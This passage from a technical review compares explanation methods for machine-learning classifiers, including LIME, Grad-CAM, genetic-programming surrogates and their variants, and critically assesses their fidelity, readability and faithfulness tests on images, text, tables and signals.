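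Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on data about income, credit and re-arrest. Its trees matched the black boxes with an average F1 score (a measure of agreement on classes, with a maximum of 1) of 0.993, compared with 0.904 for trees fitted to a mixture of real neighbours and random points. However, these scores measure agreement on the same points the trees learned from. Just adding copies of points from the rarer class to the random mixture raised its score from 0.904 to 0.965.

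The counterfactuals were a harder test, and the trees agreed with the black box on only 59% of them. In about four cases out of ten, an applicant who made the suggested change would still have got the same decision. Points near the boundary help the tree locate it, but a small error is enough to make a counterfactual fail.

In six of nine combinations of data set and model, including all three random forests, LORE's tree matched the black box's class for the input itself more often than LIME's weighted sum did. But for a neural network trained on the income data, LIME matched 99.8% of the predictions and LORE 91.8%. Guidotti and colleagues tried LIME with two to ten features and used its best score.

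### What a better fit costs the reader

The GPX benchmark did not measure how long the formulas were or whether anyone understood them. Shrestha and colleagues say that MARS is about as interpretable as linear regression, but they did not test this on people either.

Users may never see the full surrogate, because HF-LIME reduces it to a list of feature importances by combining the coefficients of all the hinges that involve each feature. Suppose the surrogate contains 3(x − 5)₊ − 3(5 − x)₊. This equals the straight line 3(x − 5), which has a slope of 3 everywhere, but the two hinge coefficients add up to zero. If the software sums them, a feature that matters at every value gets an importance of zero. The list can therefore mislead users even when the surrogate fits the classifier very well.

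Neural decision trees raise a similar problem. A single path from the root to a leaf omits most of the leaves that contribute to the output, though Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that a reader can still trace one. In an ordinary tree, the input follows one path and the other leaves have no effect. NDT-LIME replaces the yes-or-no answer at each split, coded as 1 or −1, with tanh(u), where u is the distance from the threshold. An input 0.1 above the threshold gets about 0.10 instead of 1, at least before the software tunes the network. As a result, many leaves contribute to the output.

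In the master's thesis *Indução de árvores de decisão oblíquas como explicadores de predições*, Santos (2022) evolved oblique trees, in which each split tests a weighted sum of columns instead of one column. These trees imitated the classifier significantly better than LIME and ordinary trees did, and Santos rates them as comparable to LIME in simplicity. But counting splits can understate their complexity, because an oblique tree with only two or three splits can contain as many weights as several LIME explanations.

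Zhou and Hu point out that a surrogate for the whole of a large model will either fit poorly or grow too big to read. A local surrogate partly avoids this problem because it covers less of the model. On the re-arrest data, Guidotti and colleagues' local trees were simpler and more accurate than a single tree for all the test cases, with an average depth of 4.7 compared with 12 and an F1 score of 0.992 compared with 0.935. However, each local tree applied only to cases close to one person's.

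Translating a formula into words might make it easier to read, provided the words match the formula. In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) checked for this match using two copies of Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024. One copy described a formula in plain language, and the other tried to reconstruct it from the description alone. A description passed if the two formulas differed by at most 2% of the target's standard deviation at each of 200 random points. If it failed, the first copy wrote a more detailed one, up to a fifth level of detail that described the formula term by term.

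Descriptions passed in 84% of 250 runs. The rate was 100% for a formula that just multiplied two variables and 62% for the data set with generally the longest formulas, which had 12 to 17 nodes. For the diabetes data it was 80%, usually at the second level of detail, which requires only each term and the direction of its effect. A phrase like "a higher body mass index raises the score" can't specify a coefficient to within 2%, so the descriptions that passed must also have included the numbers. They may have been little easier to read than the formulas, and Mayrhuber and colleagues did not test them on people.

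A matching description also doesn't improve a bad formula. On one artificial data set, 90% of the runs produced a description that passed, even though the formulas had an R² of only 0.12 to 0.30. An accurate description of GPX's formula for the second Boston house would likewise repeat its doubtful slope for the pupil–teacher ratio.

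## What does each method show on images, text and tables?

The tests of more flexible surrogates all used tables, where both LIME and GPX can run. Fewer of the methods suit other kinds of data. Bodria and colleagues sort explanations by form, such as importance scores for the columns of a table, a heat map for an image, highlighted words for a text and highlighted points for a time series. LIME can produce any of these once someone has decided which parts of the input to switch off. Grad-CAM needs a network whose feature maps keep the layout of the input, and GPX needs fairly few columns, each meaningful on its own.

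### Patches and heat maps

For an image, LIME gives each selected superpixel a weight, which can be negative. A common display colours superpixels green if they raise the probability of the class and red if they lower it, so a user might see that a collar lowered the probability of "wolf". Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so a dark area in its map may hold evidence against the class or no evidence at all. To see that the collar counted against "wolf", a user would need a second map, either with the gradients negated or for another class such as "husky".

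A LIME weight of 0.2 means that the patch adds roughly 0.2 to the probability, averaged over the altered pictures, so a user can compare patches from different photographs. Grad-CAM maps cannot be compared this way because the software rescales each one to its own maximum. However, the sharp outline of a LIME patch comes from the segmentation, and readers can easily mistake it for a boundary that the classifier found.

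In *Demystifying Deep Learning Decisions in Leukemia Diagnostics Using Explainable AI*, Altalhi and Alzahrani (2026) applied both methods to networks that recognise four types of leukaemia in pictures of blood cells. They report that both methods consistently highlighted the nuclei of leukaemic cells, which fits what doctors look for. If the maps had highlighted the edge of the slide instead, that would have been a good reason to distrust the network.

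A map that highlights the nucleus is weaker evidence that the network is sound. The 66,550 pictures came from seven public collections, and 623 of those showing chronic myeloid leukaemia were taken with a smartphone camera. If that camera gave its pictures a slight tint, a network could recognise the disease partly by the colour of the nucleus, and both methods would still highlight the nucleus.

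### LEGO bricks, brain scans and wheat

Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, trained a convolutional network to list the LEGO bricks in a photograph. Each photograph showed one to ten bricks from a set of 85 types. They then asked ten people whether a Grad-CAM map or a LIME explanation of the same picture made them trust the network more. Each person made ten such choices, and on average 80% chose Grad-CAM.

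Ten people is a very small sample. They also did not know which brick the network had named, so they could not check whether the highlighted area contained it. They may just have preferred the look of the heat maps.

It is also doubtful that the network deserved their trust. It got 84.7% of its present-or-absent decisions right. At most 10 of the 85 brick types appear in any picture, so marking every type absent would have been right at least 88% of the time. The network scored lower partly because its training penalised missed bricks much more heavily than false alarms.

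Cian and colleagues found Grad-CAM more useful for debugging too. Its maps showed that the network sometimes responded to the background, sometimes to all the bricks together and sometimes to just one. An earlier version of the network had learned to classify every brick as absent, and its Grad-CAM map was empty except for one corner. They learned little from the LIME pictures, probably in part because they showed the 40 patches with the largest positive weights, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues had shown ten. Cian and colleagues still consider the methods complementary, because LIME's linear model is easier to put into words and its patches show how the network treats groups of similar pixels. They describe their evaluation as qualitative and informal.

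*Comparative analysis of interpretable artificial intelligence methods* (Kuszewska and Charytanowicz, 2026) is a newer comparison that includes SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. It uses five data sets, one of which contains both X-ray images of wheat grains and tabular measurements. The table shows the methods' fidelity scores, with the seconds per explanation in brackets.

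| Data | Grad-CAM | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (images) | 0.682 (0.16) | 0.725 (24.2) | 0.417 (15.7) |
| Brain scans (images) | 0.950 (0.47) | 0.804 (28.3) | 0.781 (43.7) |
| Wheat grains (images) | 0.717 (0.11) | 0.898 (13.1) | 0.318 (5.8) |
| Iris flowers (table) | – | 0.881 (0.15) | 0.961 (0.02) |
| Red wine (table) | – | 0.521 (3.01) | 0.350 (0.24) |
| Wheat grains (table) | – | 0.671 (0.72) | 0.557 (0.14) |

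The running times are the clearest result. Grad-CAM was about 50 to 100 times faster than LIME on images, and LIME was about 5 to 13 times faster than SHAP on tables. The fidelity scores are harder to interpret. Grad-CAM has no surrogate, so its scores can't measure fidelity in the usual sense, and Kuszewska and Charytanowicz define the measure only as how well an explanation reflects the model's decision. Some figures may also contain copying errors, because LIME's scores for stability (0.732) and comprehensiveness (0.147), which measures how well an explanation captures the most influential features, are identical on brain scans and wheat images.

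LIME had a higher stability score than SHAP on all three tables, for example 0.980 against 0.938 on the iris data, although Kuszewska and Charytanowicz's abstract says that SHAP gave more consistent explanations on tables. Their overall conclusion, that no method is best at everything, is safer.

Grad-CAM works best on their handwritten characters. The maps highlighted the accent above the Polish letter "ś" and the vertical line through "$", which distinguish the two shapes. The coarse grid was hardly a problem because the images seem to have been only 32 pixels wide and the last convolutional maps 16 cells wide. Each cell would then have covered 2 by 2 pixels, compared with 32 by 32 in a typical ResNet.

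For the wheat, the image explanations tended to highlight the grain's outline and central groove, while the table explanations emphasised its circumference, asymmetry and groove length. Kuszewska and Charytanowicz see this as partial agreement. However, the two sets of explanations are for separately trained networks, and an X-ray of a single grain shows little besides an outline and a groove.

### Choosing patches by evolution

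LIME estimates a weight for each patch of an image and displays the patches with the highest weights. A genetic algorithm can instead search directly for a good set of patches. *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2022) presents one such method, E-LIME. It divides a picture into 100 patches, called superpixels, and represents each candidate explanation as a list of 100 ones and zeros. E-LIME blacks out the patches marked zero, and the candidate's fitness is the probability the network then gives to the original class. The search starts with 100 random lists and breeds them for 50 generations.

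The network often gave its predicted class a higher probability for the winning pictures than for the originals. For a photograph of a Samoyed dog, MobileNet's probability rose from 0.52 to an average of 0.99 over 30 runs. The remaining patches are therefore sufficient for the prediction, at least against a black background, but some may be unnecessary because the fitness score has no penalty for keeping a useless patch. Nor are the missing patches necessarily irrelevant. The explanation for DenseNet kept only one of the Samoyed's ears, and the other may have been redundant once the first was there.

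Wang and colleagues report that E-LIME takes less than a minute, compared with ten minutes for LIME. Most of this gain may come from newer hardware, because the ten minutes matches what Ribeiro and colleagues reported for Inception in 2016, and E-LIME runs the network on about 5,000 altered pictures, five times the default number in LIME's software.

Nematzadeh, García-Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic local explanation*, describe MOGAE (Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithm Explainer), which searches for a high class probability with few visible patches. These two goals often conflict, so the search returns a set of compromises that no other candidate beats on both. MOGAE keeps the patches that appear in most of the compromises the network still classifies correctly. It then removes anything outside a rough region, which it finds beforehand by trying every combination of five large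 patches.

MOGAE was tested on four citrus leaves, using a ResNet that recognises leaf diseases. The error is the distance between the highlighted area and an outline drawn by agricultural experts, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. For a leaf with greening disease, MOGAE's error was 0.13 and LIME's was about 0.82. For a leaf with canker, MOGAE's error was 0.25 and LIME's was at least 0.87.

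These scores measure plausibility, because they compare each explanation with the areas experts marked as diseased, and the network may have used something else. LIME gave negative weights to some of the diseased areas on the greening leaf. Nematzadeh and colleagues call this a critical shortcoming, but it could also be a correct description of a network that had learned the wrong cue. MOGAE shows only positive patches, so it could not reveal such a problem. It was also slower than LIME, taking 1,025 seconds for one leaf compared with 120 seconds for the same number of altered pictures.

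Both of these methods evolve a list of patches, but GPX evolves a formula, which would be close to useless on raw pixels. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 colour values. GPX tries about 2,000 formulas per explanation, so even if each used five different values, at least 93% of the values would never be used. The result might be something like "green at row 112, column 87, minus red at row 40, column 203", which doesn't identify an ear or a fretboard. If the dog moved one pixel to the left, the same formula would use colours from different points on its fur.

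A formula that imitated the network's filters would need thousands of terms. Malafaia, Bosman and colleagues (2024) say more generally in *MultiFIX* that genetic programming suits image analysis less well than deep learning. A formula over superpixels would be more readable, because a product of two terms could express that both eyes must be visible.

### Words in a text

For a text, LIME returns words with positive or negative weights, usually shown as coloured highlights. These are easy to read, but the list of ones and zeros behind them records only which words are present. "Long but not good" and "good but not long" contain the same four words. LIME deletes words but never reorders them, so it can't show which word "not" applies to. The software has an option, intended for classifiers that use word order, to treat each occurrence of a word separately, but it still doesn't reorder them.

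The way an explanation is displayed can also cause problems. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) covers how LIME and SHAP explanations appear in right-to-left languages such as Arabic.

Deleting words also breaks the grammar. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". A sentiment classifier may still work on such text, but the problem is much worse for a classifier that judges grammar, since almost every deletion creates a new error.

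LIME-LLM keeps the words marked 1 and uses a large language model to replace the rest. The replacements are meant to preserve the predicted class in half of the 20 versions and reverse it in the other half. LIME-LLM then fits the usual weighted sum.

The weights now depend on the replacement words, just as they depend on the generated backgrounds in LIME-G. Suppose a classifier gives "The movie was bad" a 0.95 probability of being negative. Replacing "bad" with "dull" lowers the probability to 0.90, while replacing it with "great" lowers it to 0.05. The effect of "bad" is then 0.05 when compared with "dull" and 0.90 when compared with "great", or about 0.48 on average. Deleting the word might give another value.

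Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 sentences that BERT, a language model from 2018, had classified correctly after being trained on each task. People had marked the words that justified each label. The score is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random ranking would get 0.5. Integrated gradients, which needs access to the network, is included for comparison.

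| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM did best on all three tasks, but LIME's score of 0.255 on grammar is suspicious. Mihaila and colleagues say that the broken sentences LIME creates by deleting words provide no signal, but a method with no signal should score about 0.5. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745, higher than any score in the table. SHAP, which also deletes words, scored 0.544. Something other than broken grammar must have contributed to LIME's low score, perhaps a reversed sign, so LIME-LLM's reported 135% improvement on this task is hard to accept.

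Agreement with human markings is also a measure of plausibility, although the paper calls it fidelity. LIME-LLM has an advantage on this measure because the language model is given the target label, and the procedure prefers to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words. The explanation may therefore partly reflect the language model's own criteria for a negative sentence. The choice of language model also affected the score, which on sentiment was 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.578 with GPT-4.1.

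*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) explains a new text without perturbing it. It trains a second neural network to predict importance scores from the language model's internal representation of the words. On four tasks, including sentiment and fake news, its scores agreed with those of LIME and SHAP more than 92% of the time, and it was about a hundred times faster. The speed makes it useful for explaining many texts, but a network trained to match importance scores will also tend to learn their mistakes.

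Grad-CAM works on text if the classifier is convolutional. The network represents each word as a list of numbers and slides its filters along the sentence, for example three words at a time. Each feature map is a single row with one cell per position, and the usual formula gives a score for each short phrase.

Many of these networks keep only the highest activation from each filter, which Grad-CAM handles badly. Suppose a filter for praise has an activation of 5 at "really great acting" and 4 at "lovely music throughout", and each point adds 1 to the class score. Only the 5 reaches the score, so the gradient is 1 at the first phrase and 0 at the second. Grad-CAM applies the average gradient to both phrases, so the second appears 80% as bright as the first, whereas HiResCAM would leave it blank. The fainter highlight isn't entirely wrong, because the second phrase would add 4 to the score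 if the first were deleted, but deleting only the second wouldn't change the score.

BERT and most newer language models are transformers, so Grad-CAM has to be adapted for them, as it does for vision transformers. If GPX is given text with one column for each word in the vocabulary, it may have to handle thousands of columns, and adding random noise could produce impossible word counts, such as −0.7 for "good".

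### Columns in a table

Grad-CAM usually cannot be applied to tables, even when the model is a neural network, because an ordinary network for tables mixes all the columns in its first layer and so has no feature maps to turn into a heatmap. Kuszewska and Charytanowicz used convolutional networks for the wine and wheat tables, with filters that slide along the columns, but they did not apply Grad-CAM to those networks.

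Grad-CAM could have produced a map for a table, but the position of a column usually means nothing. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph belong together, while alcohol may sit next to sulphates in a wine table only because the columns were entered in that order. A highlighted cell could cover several unrelated columns, and retraining the network with the columns in a different order could produce a different map.

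LIME and GPX both suit tables, but they give readers different information. Suppose a model's risk score rises when a patient's temperature is too high or too low. For a patient at 39 °C, LIME might show that a temperature above 37.4 °C raises the risk, with one weight for the whole range. For a patient at 37 °C, it might give the normal range a negative weight. Both explanations are easy to understand, but neither shows how much a change of half a degree would matter.

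GPX could return (temperature − 37)², which covers both patients and gives the slope at any temperature, but only if its search found a constant close to 37. LIME is therefore the better choice for a reader who wants a few reasons in words. GPX is worth the extra effort when the reader wants to know how variables combine or how steeply the output changes, and can check the formula against the model.

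### Rows and pictures that could not exist

Both methods usually change each column independently, which can produce impossible rows. The wheat table includes the area and circumference of each grain. Independent noise might produce a grain with a circumference of 13 millimetres and an area of 18 square millimetres, but a circle, which has the largest possible area for its circumference, would have an area of only 13.4 square millimetres.

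Categories cause similar problems. A table of skin lesions might use six columns for six body sites, with a one in the column for the right site and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the sites are equally common and LIME's software treats them as separate columns. Each column then gets a one with probability 1/6, so only (5/6)⁵, or about 40%, of the rows have exactly one site. The other 60% have none or several. Declaring the site as a single categorical column avoids this. GPX's noise is worse because it could give a lesion a value of 0.8 for the head and −0.3 for the leg.

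Impossible rows are a problem because training has put little constraint on the model's outputs for them. Suppose two columns, a and b, are always equal in the training data. The models a, b and 3a − 2b then make identical predictions for every real row. Adding independent noise to the columns makes these predictions differ, and a linear surrogate for the last model would give b a weight of −2.

The negative weight on column b describes the model's arithmetic correctly, but someone might conclude that people with a higher b get lower predictions. In reality, column a rises along with b, and the prediction rises too. Changing the columns together would avoid this misunderstanding, but it would no longer show which column the model uses. An engineer looking for faults may want the separate weights, because the columns could stop rising together in future data. An applicant asking about a decision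 probably needs to know what would happen in realistic cases.

Greyed patches have the same effect on images, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and a flat patch with sharp edges breaks that correlation. The patch may even count as evidence, since a uniform dark area on a brain scan, for example, could resemble fluid or damaged tissue. Similarly, E-LIME's black background gives every animal an artificial silhouette.

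Some removals produce realistic inputs. Covering the accent on "ś" with the colour of the paper gives an ordinary "s". By default, LIME fills a superpixel with its average colour, which would leave the accent in place if the superpixel contained only ink. Users should look at some of the altered inputs before they trust the weights.

### Signals and mixed data

In a network for signals such as heartbeats or machine vibrations, the filters slide along the time axis. Grad-CAM's formula still applies, with one position index instead of two, and produces a strip that shows when the evidence for a class occurred. Nematzadeh and colleagues cite earlier research on vibration signals that found the maps lost resolution in deeper layers and combined several layers to recover it.

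The loss of detail can matter. If a network halves the length of a signal five times, each cell covers 32 readings, or 0.13 seconds at 250 readings per second. That is slightly longer than the main spike of a normal heartbeat, so the map could show which beat looked abnormal but not which part of it. A strip along the time axis also helps little when the evidence is a steady hum, because the whole strip may light up.

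LIME can switch off segments of a signal such as a heart trace, but someone has to choose what replaces them. Flattening one heartbeat creates a pause, which may itself be a symptom. GPX would have the same trouble with thousands of raw readings as with pixels, so it is better suited to a few summary measurements, such as the height of the peaks and the time between them.

MultiFIX is a design for models that combine images with a table of patient data, as doctors often do. One network reduces the image to at most three numbers, a second does the same for the table, and a third combines these numbers into a prediction. After training, Grad-CAM shows which parts of the image raise each image number. Genetic programming then replaces the other two networks with short formulas.

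These become part of the model, unlike the formulas from GPX, so those two parts contain no hidden network that the explanation could misrepresent. They also apply to every input, not only those in one neighbourhood. The image network is still a black box.

In *A Step towards Interpretable Multimodal AI Models with MultiFIX*, Malafaia, Schlender and colleagues (2025) tested the design on artificial data, with pictures of coloured shapes and tables of ten random numbers. In one task, the answer was "yes" if either the picture contained a circle or the first number was larger than the second, but not both. Neither the picture nor the table alone gives any information about the answer. Replacing the two networks with formulas raised balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the classes, from 0.940 to 0.975. Across four tasks, the change ranged from a loss of 0.006 to a gain of 0.075. However,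 the hidden rules in these tasks were themselves short formulas, and real data may not follow such rules.

The heat maps were hard to read without the formulas. In one task, the image network learned a number that was high when there was no circle, so the map was almost empty for pictures with a circle. In the most complex task, the image network's numbers mixed information about circles and triangles, and the researchers had to plot them for many pictures to interpret them.

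The earlier MultiFIX paper has a medical example with 1,000 pictures of skin lesions and each patient's age, sex and lesion site. The combined model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.812, compared with 0.806 for the images alone. The gain was so small because the final formula reduced to a single number from the image and ignored the patient data. A Grad-CAM map alone could not have shown this, because it shows only where in the image the evidence lies.

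The table below summarises which method suits which data.

| Data | LIME | Grad-CAM | GPX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Patches for and against a class | Coarse map of positive evidence, for convolutional networks | Unreadable on raw pixels |
| Text | Words for and against a class, without their order | Highlighted phrases, for convolutional networks | Only with a few word columns |
| Tables | Signed weights, usually for ranges of values | No meaningful map | Formula with slopes and interactions |
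| Signals | Signed weights for segments | Strip along the time axis, for convolutional networks | Only on summary measurements |
| Images with tables | Possible if the user defines components for both | Image part only | Table part only |

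## Do the explanations reflect what the classifier relies on?

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows what a deep network relied on for a particular photograph, so there is no known correct explanation to compare with LIME's or Grad-CAM's. Researchers instead test for properties that a faithful explanation should have, but an explanation can pass or fail most of these tests for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

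### Models with known reasons

The most direct test uses a model simple enough for researchers to see what it relies on. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews so that no prediction depended on more than ten words. With ten words per explanation, LIME found on average over 90% of the words the model had used.

This was an encouraging start, but the test was easy. The score counts only how many of the right words appear, so if a prediction used four words, LIME could list all four along with six irrelevant ones and still score 100%. The score also ignores the sign of each weight. In addition, the test used models that people can read, which need LIME least.

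We can also partly know what a large network relies on if it can only succeed by using a certain part of the picture. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network to identify the added shape, if any, and another to name the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. A faithful heat map should highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Heat maps from plain pixel gradients and guided backpropagation did this, but Yona and Greenfeld did not test Grad-CAM.

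For Grad-CAM, the closest equivalent is a test by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, who cut a VGG network off from the bottom of the picture. About 22% of the map's strength still fell in a strip the network could not use. This is unusually strong evidence of a fault, because the researchers knew for certain that the strip had no effect on the prediction.

The GPX benchmark measured only fidelity. A simple additional test could use a short formula as the black box, so that the inputs it relies on are known, and include several extra columns that the formula ignores. The test would then measure how often GPX leaves those columns out.

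### Covering parts of the picture

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion, which covers one patch of a picture at a time and records how much the class score changes. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if both methods rank all locations in the same order of importance and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.254.

A correlation of 0.254 is weak. Its square is 0.065, so the order in one map accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the order of the other. With a correlation of this size, the maps typically agree on which of two randomly picked places matters more about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

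The low figure doesn't show that Grad-CAM is unfaithful, though, because occlusion has faults too. If one visible ear is enough for a network to recognize a dog, covering either ear alone changes little, and the occlusion map marks neither as important. The patch itself can also affect the network's output. Occlusion is another explanation method, so comparing Grad-CAM with it can't show which is right.

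### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked the more basic question of whether a heat map depends at all on what the network has learned. An edge detector can outline a bird without any network, and they found that its output looked strikingly like the maps from some popular explanation methods.

The main test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down through the layers. If the heat map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. A second test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

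Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps in several ways, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. Although Grad-CAM passed overall, its SSIM scores on Inception were clustered with those of the two failing methods, at the end of the scale that indicates little change.

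Yona and Greenfeld object that the result depends on the task. An ordinary picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even a random network may produce a map that highlights it, and this isn't a flaw in the explanation method. They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which pictures were damaged. Guided backpropagation had failed the original test but passed this version, giving clearly different maps for the trained network and a random one.

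Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. First, a method that returned random specks would get an excellent score, because its maps from before and after the scrambling would be unrelated. Second, the test penalises some similarities that a faithful map ought to have. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, whatever their weights, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are scrambled.

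The same reasoning applies to Grad-CAM. In a cell where every feature map is zero, the Grad-CAM total is zero whatever the weights. A ResNet also has a path that carries activations around each group of layers. Binder and colleagues found that the class scores of a ResNet-34 before and after scrambling a layer could remain clearly correlated. If the network still behaves in much the same way, its explanation shouldn't change completely.

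They also found that guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients in an occlusion test, but much worse when they scrambled the weights. So a map that stays the same after scrambling is a bad sign, but a larger change doesn't mean the method is better.

In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise 38 hand signs. The trained network's Grad-CAM maps highlighted the signing hand. After they randomised the classifier and the final stage of the network, the maps collapsed to a nearly uniform field, as maps should if they depend on the learned weights.

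The change in Grad-CAM's heatmaps was expected, because Grad-CAM took its feature maps from the same final stage that was scrambled. The scrambling therefore affected both the feature maps and the gradients that weight them. The result rules out that Grad-CAM was just tracing edges, but it doesn't show that the network used the highlighted fingers.

A good score can also come from a fault in the measure. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) used three randomisation scores for which lower is better. Grad-CAM's scores were all zero or close to it, which looks nearly perfect, but the researchers attributed this to a known problem with applying such scores to gradient-based methods and concluded that the scores are unsuitable for Grad-CAM.

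### Deleting and restoring pixels

If a heat map is faithful, removing the brightest areas first should quickly lower the probability of the predicted class. The deletion test removes pixels in that order and records the probability at each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred or empty picture and restores the brightest areas first, so a higher score is better. Researchers usually compare both scores with those for a random order.

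Ahmed and Syfullah ran these tests on 200 pictures of hand signs, replacing the deleted pixels with a blurred version of the picture.

| Order of pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

Grad-CAM beat the random order by a wide margin. It also beat Grad-CAM++, whose maps focused more tightly on the fingers. Ahmed and Syfullah argue that the network used the whole hand, so the sharper maps left out some of the evidence.

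However, a random order is a weak baseline. Any map that covered the hand and left out the wall behind it would probably have done much better than random, even an outline drawn by someone who had never seen the network. The scores are good evidence that the network used the hand and not the background, but much weaker evidence about which parts of the hand it used.

The same tests gave a different result on leaves. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained a similar network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. In the insertion test, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.932 and 0.925, only slightly better than the 0.902 for a random order. In the deletion test, they scored 0.356 and 0.340, against 0.225 for the random order, so removing the highlighted pixels first was less damaging than removing pixels at random.

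Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the picture and the signs of disease are spread across it, so plenty of evidence remains after one compact region is removed. This is plausible, but blurring in random order also scatters small spots over the whole leaf, which may spoil its texture everywhere. The team considers insertion more informative for such pictures and may be right, but a researcher who chooses which test to believe after seeing the scores can make almost any method look faithful.

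The deletion score also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven explanation methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They replaced patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which prevents the transformer from using a patch. The table shows deletion scores for three of the methods and for deleting patches in random order. Gradient attention rollout combines a transformer's attention values and gradients across its layers.

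| Replacement | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 | 0.355 |
| White | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 | 0.409 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 | 0.476 |
| Attention masking | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 | 0.512 |

Gradient attention rollout ranked first with black patches, Grad-CAM ranked first with white ones, and the two tied with attention masking. These differences are too small to show that either method is better, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap in every row. With black patches, for example, the interval is 0.304 to 0.342 for Grad-CAM and 0.311 to 0.342 for gradient attention rollout.

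The change in the random order's score is more striking. With black patches, no method did much better than random, although Grad-CAM had a clear advantage with every other replacement. The black value was far outside the range of the scans, so the first few patches may have disrupted the network wherever they were, a common danger with unrealistic inputs. A researcher who tried only black patches could have concluded that all the maps were worthless.

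Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it adds no artificial pixels. But it works only on transformers, and a scan with parts missing may still be unlike any the network was trained on. The network was also right on only 57% of the test scans. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, since even a poor classifier relies on something in the scan, but the ranking could be different for a better one.

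Another way to avoid unfamiliar pictures is to remove the highlighted pixels from the training data and train a new network. Poolpol and colleagues cite a benchmark of this kind in which several methods did little better than random rankings. But the new network may learn to use evidence that the original ignored. If its accuracy stays high, the highlighted pixels were replaceable, but the original network may still have relied on them.

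Faithfulness measures can also disagree about the same explanations. Göller and colleagues trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny on three sets of 80 image classes and saved each network at ten stages of training, which gave 90 model states with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. They explained each state with Grad-CAM and with CRAFT, which finds recurring visual concepts in a network's activations and ranks them by importance.

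Faithfulness Correlation, one of their measures, compares the importance of the removed features with the resulting change in the prediction. It showed no consistent trend with accuracy for either method. This isn't a problem in itself, because an inaccurate network can have a faithful explanation. For CRAFT, they also used two other measures, one that removes the most important concepts first and one that retrains the network without them. Both rose with accuracy for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. Their evidence that more complex networks have more faithful explanations therefore comes from CRAFT and not Grad-CAM, although they state the conclusion generally.

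### When two methods disagree

Because there is no agreed test of faithfulness, many people try several methods and hope that they match. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

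Krishna and colleagues defined measures for these complaints. Suppose one explanation of a loan decision lists income (+), debt (−) and age (+), in that order, and another lists income (+), age (+) and job (−). They share two of their three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Both shared features have the same sign in each list, so sign agreement is also 2/3. Only income is in the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3.

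These measures need a baseline because lists can overlap by chance. One test compared the top five of the seven features in the COMPAS data. Two random lists of five from those seven would have a feature agreement of 0.71 on average and never less than 0.6. Rank agreement can instead understate how similar two lists are. If one method adds a new word at the top of an otherwise identical list, every other word moves down a place and rank agreement falls to zero.

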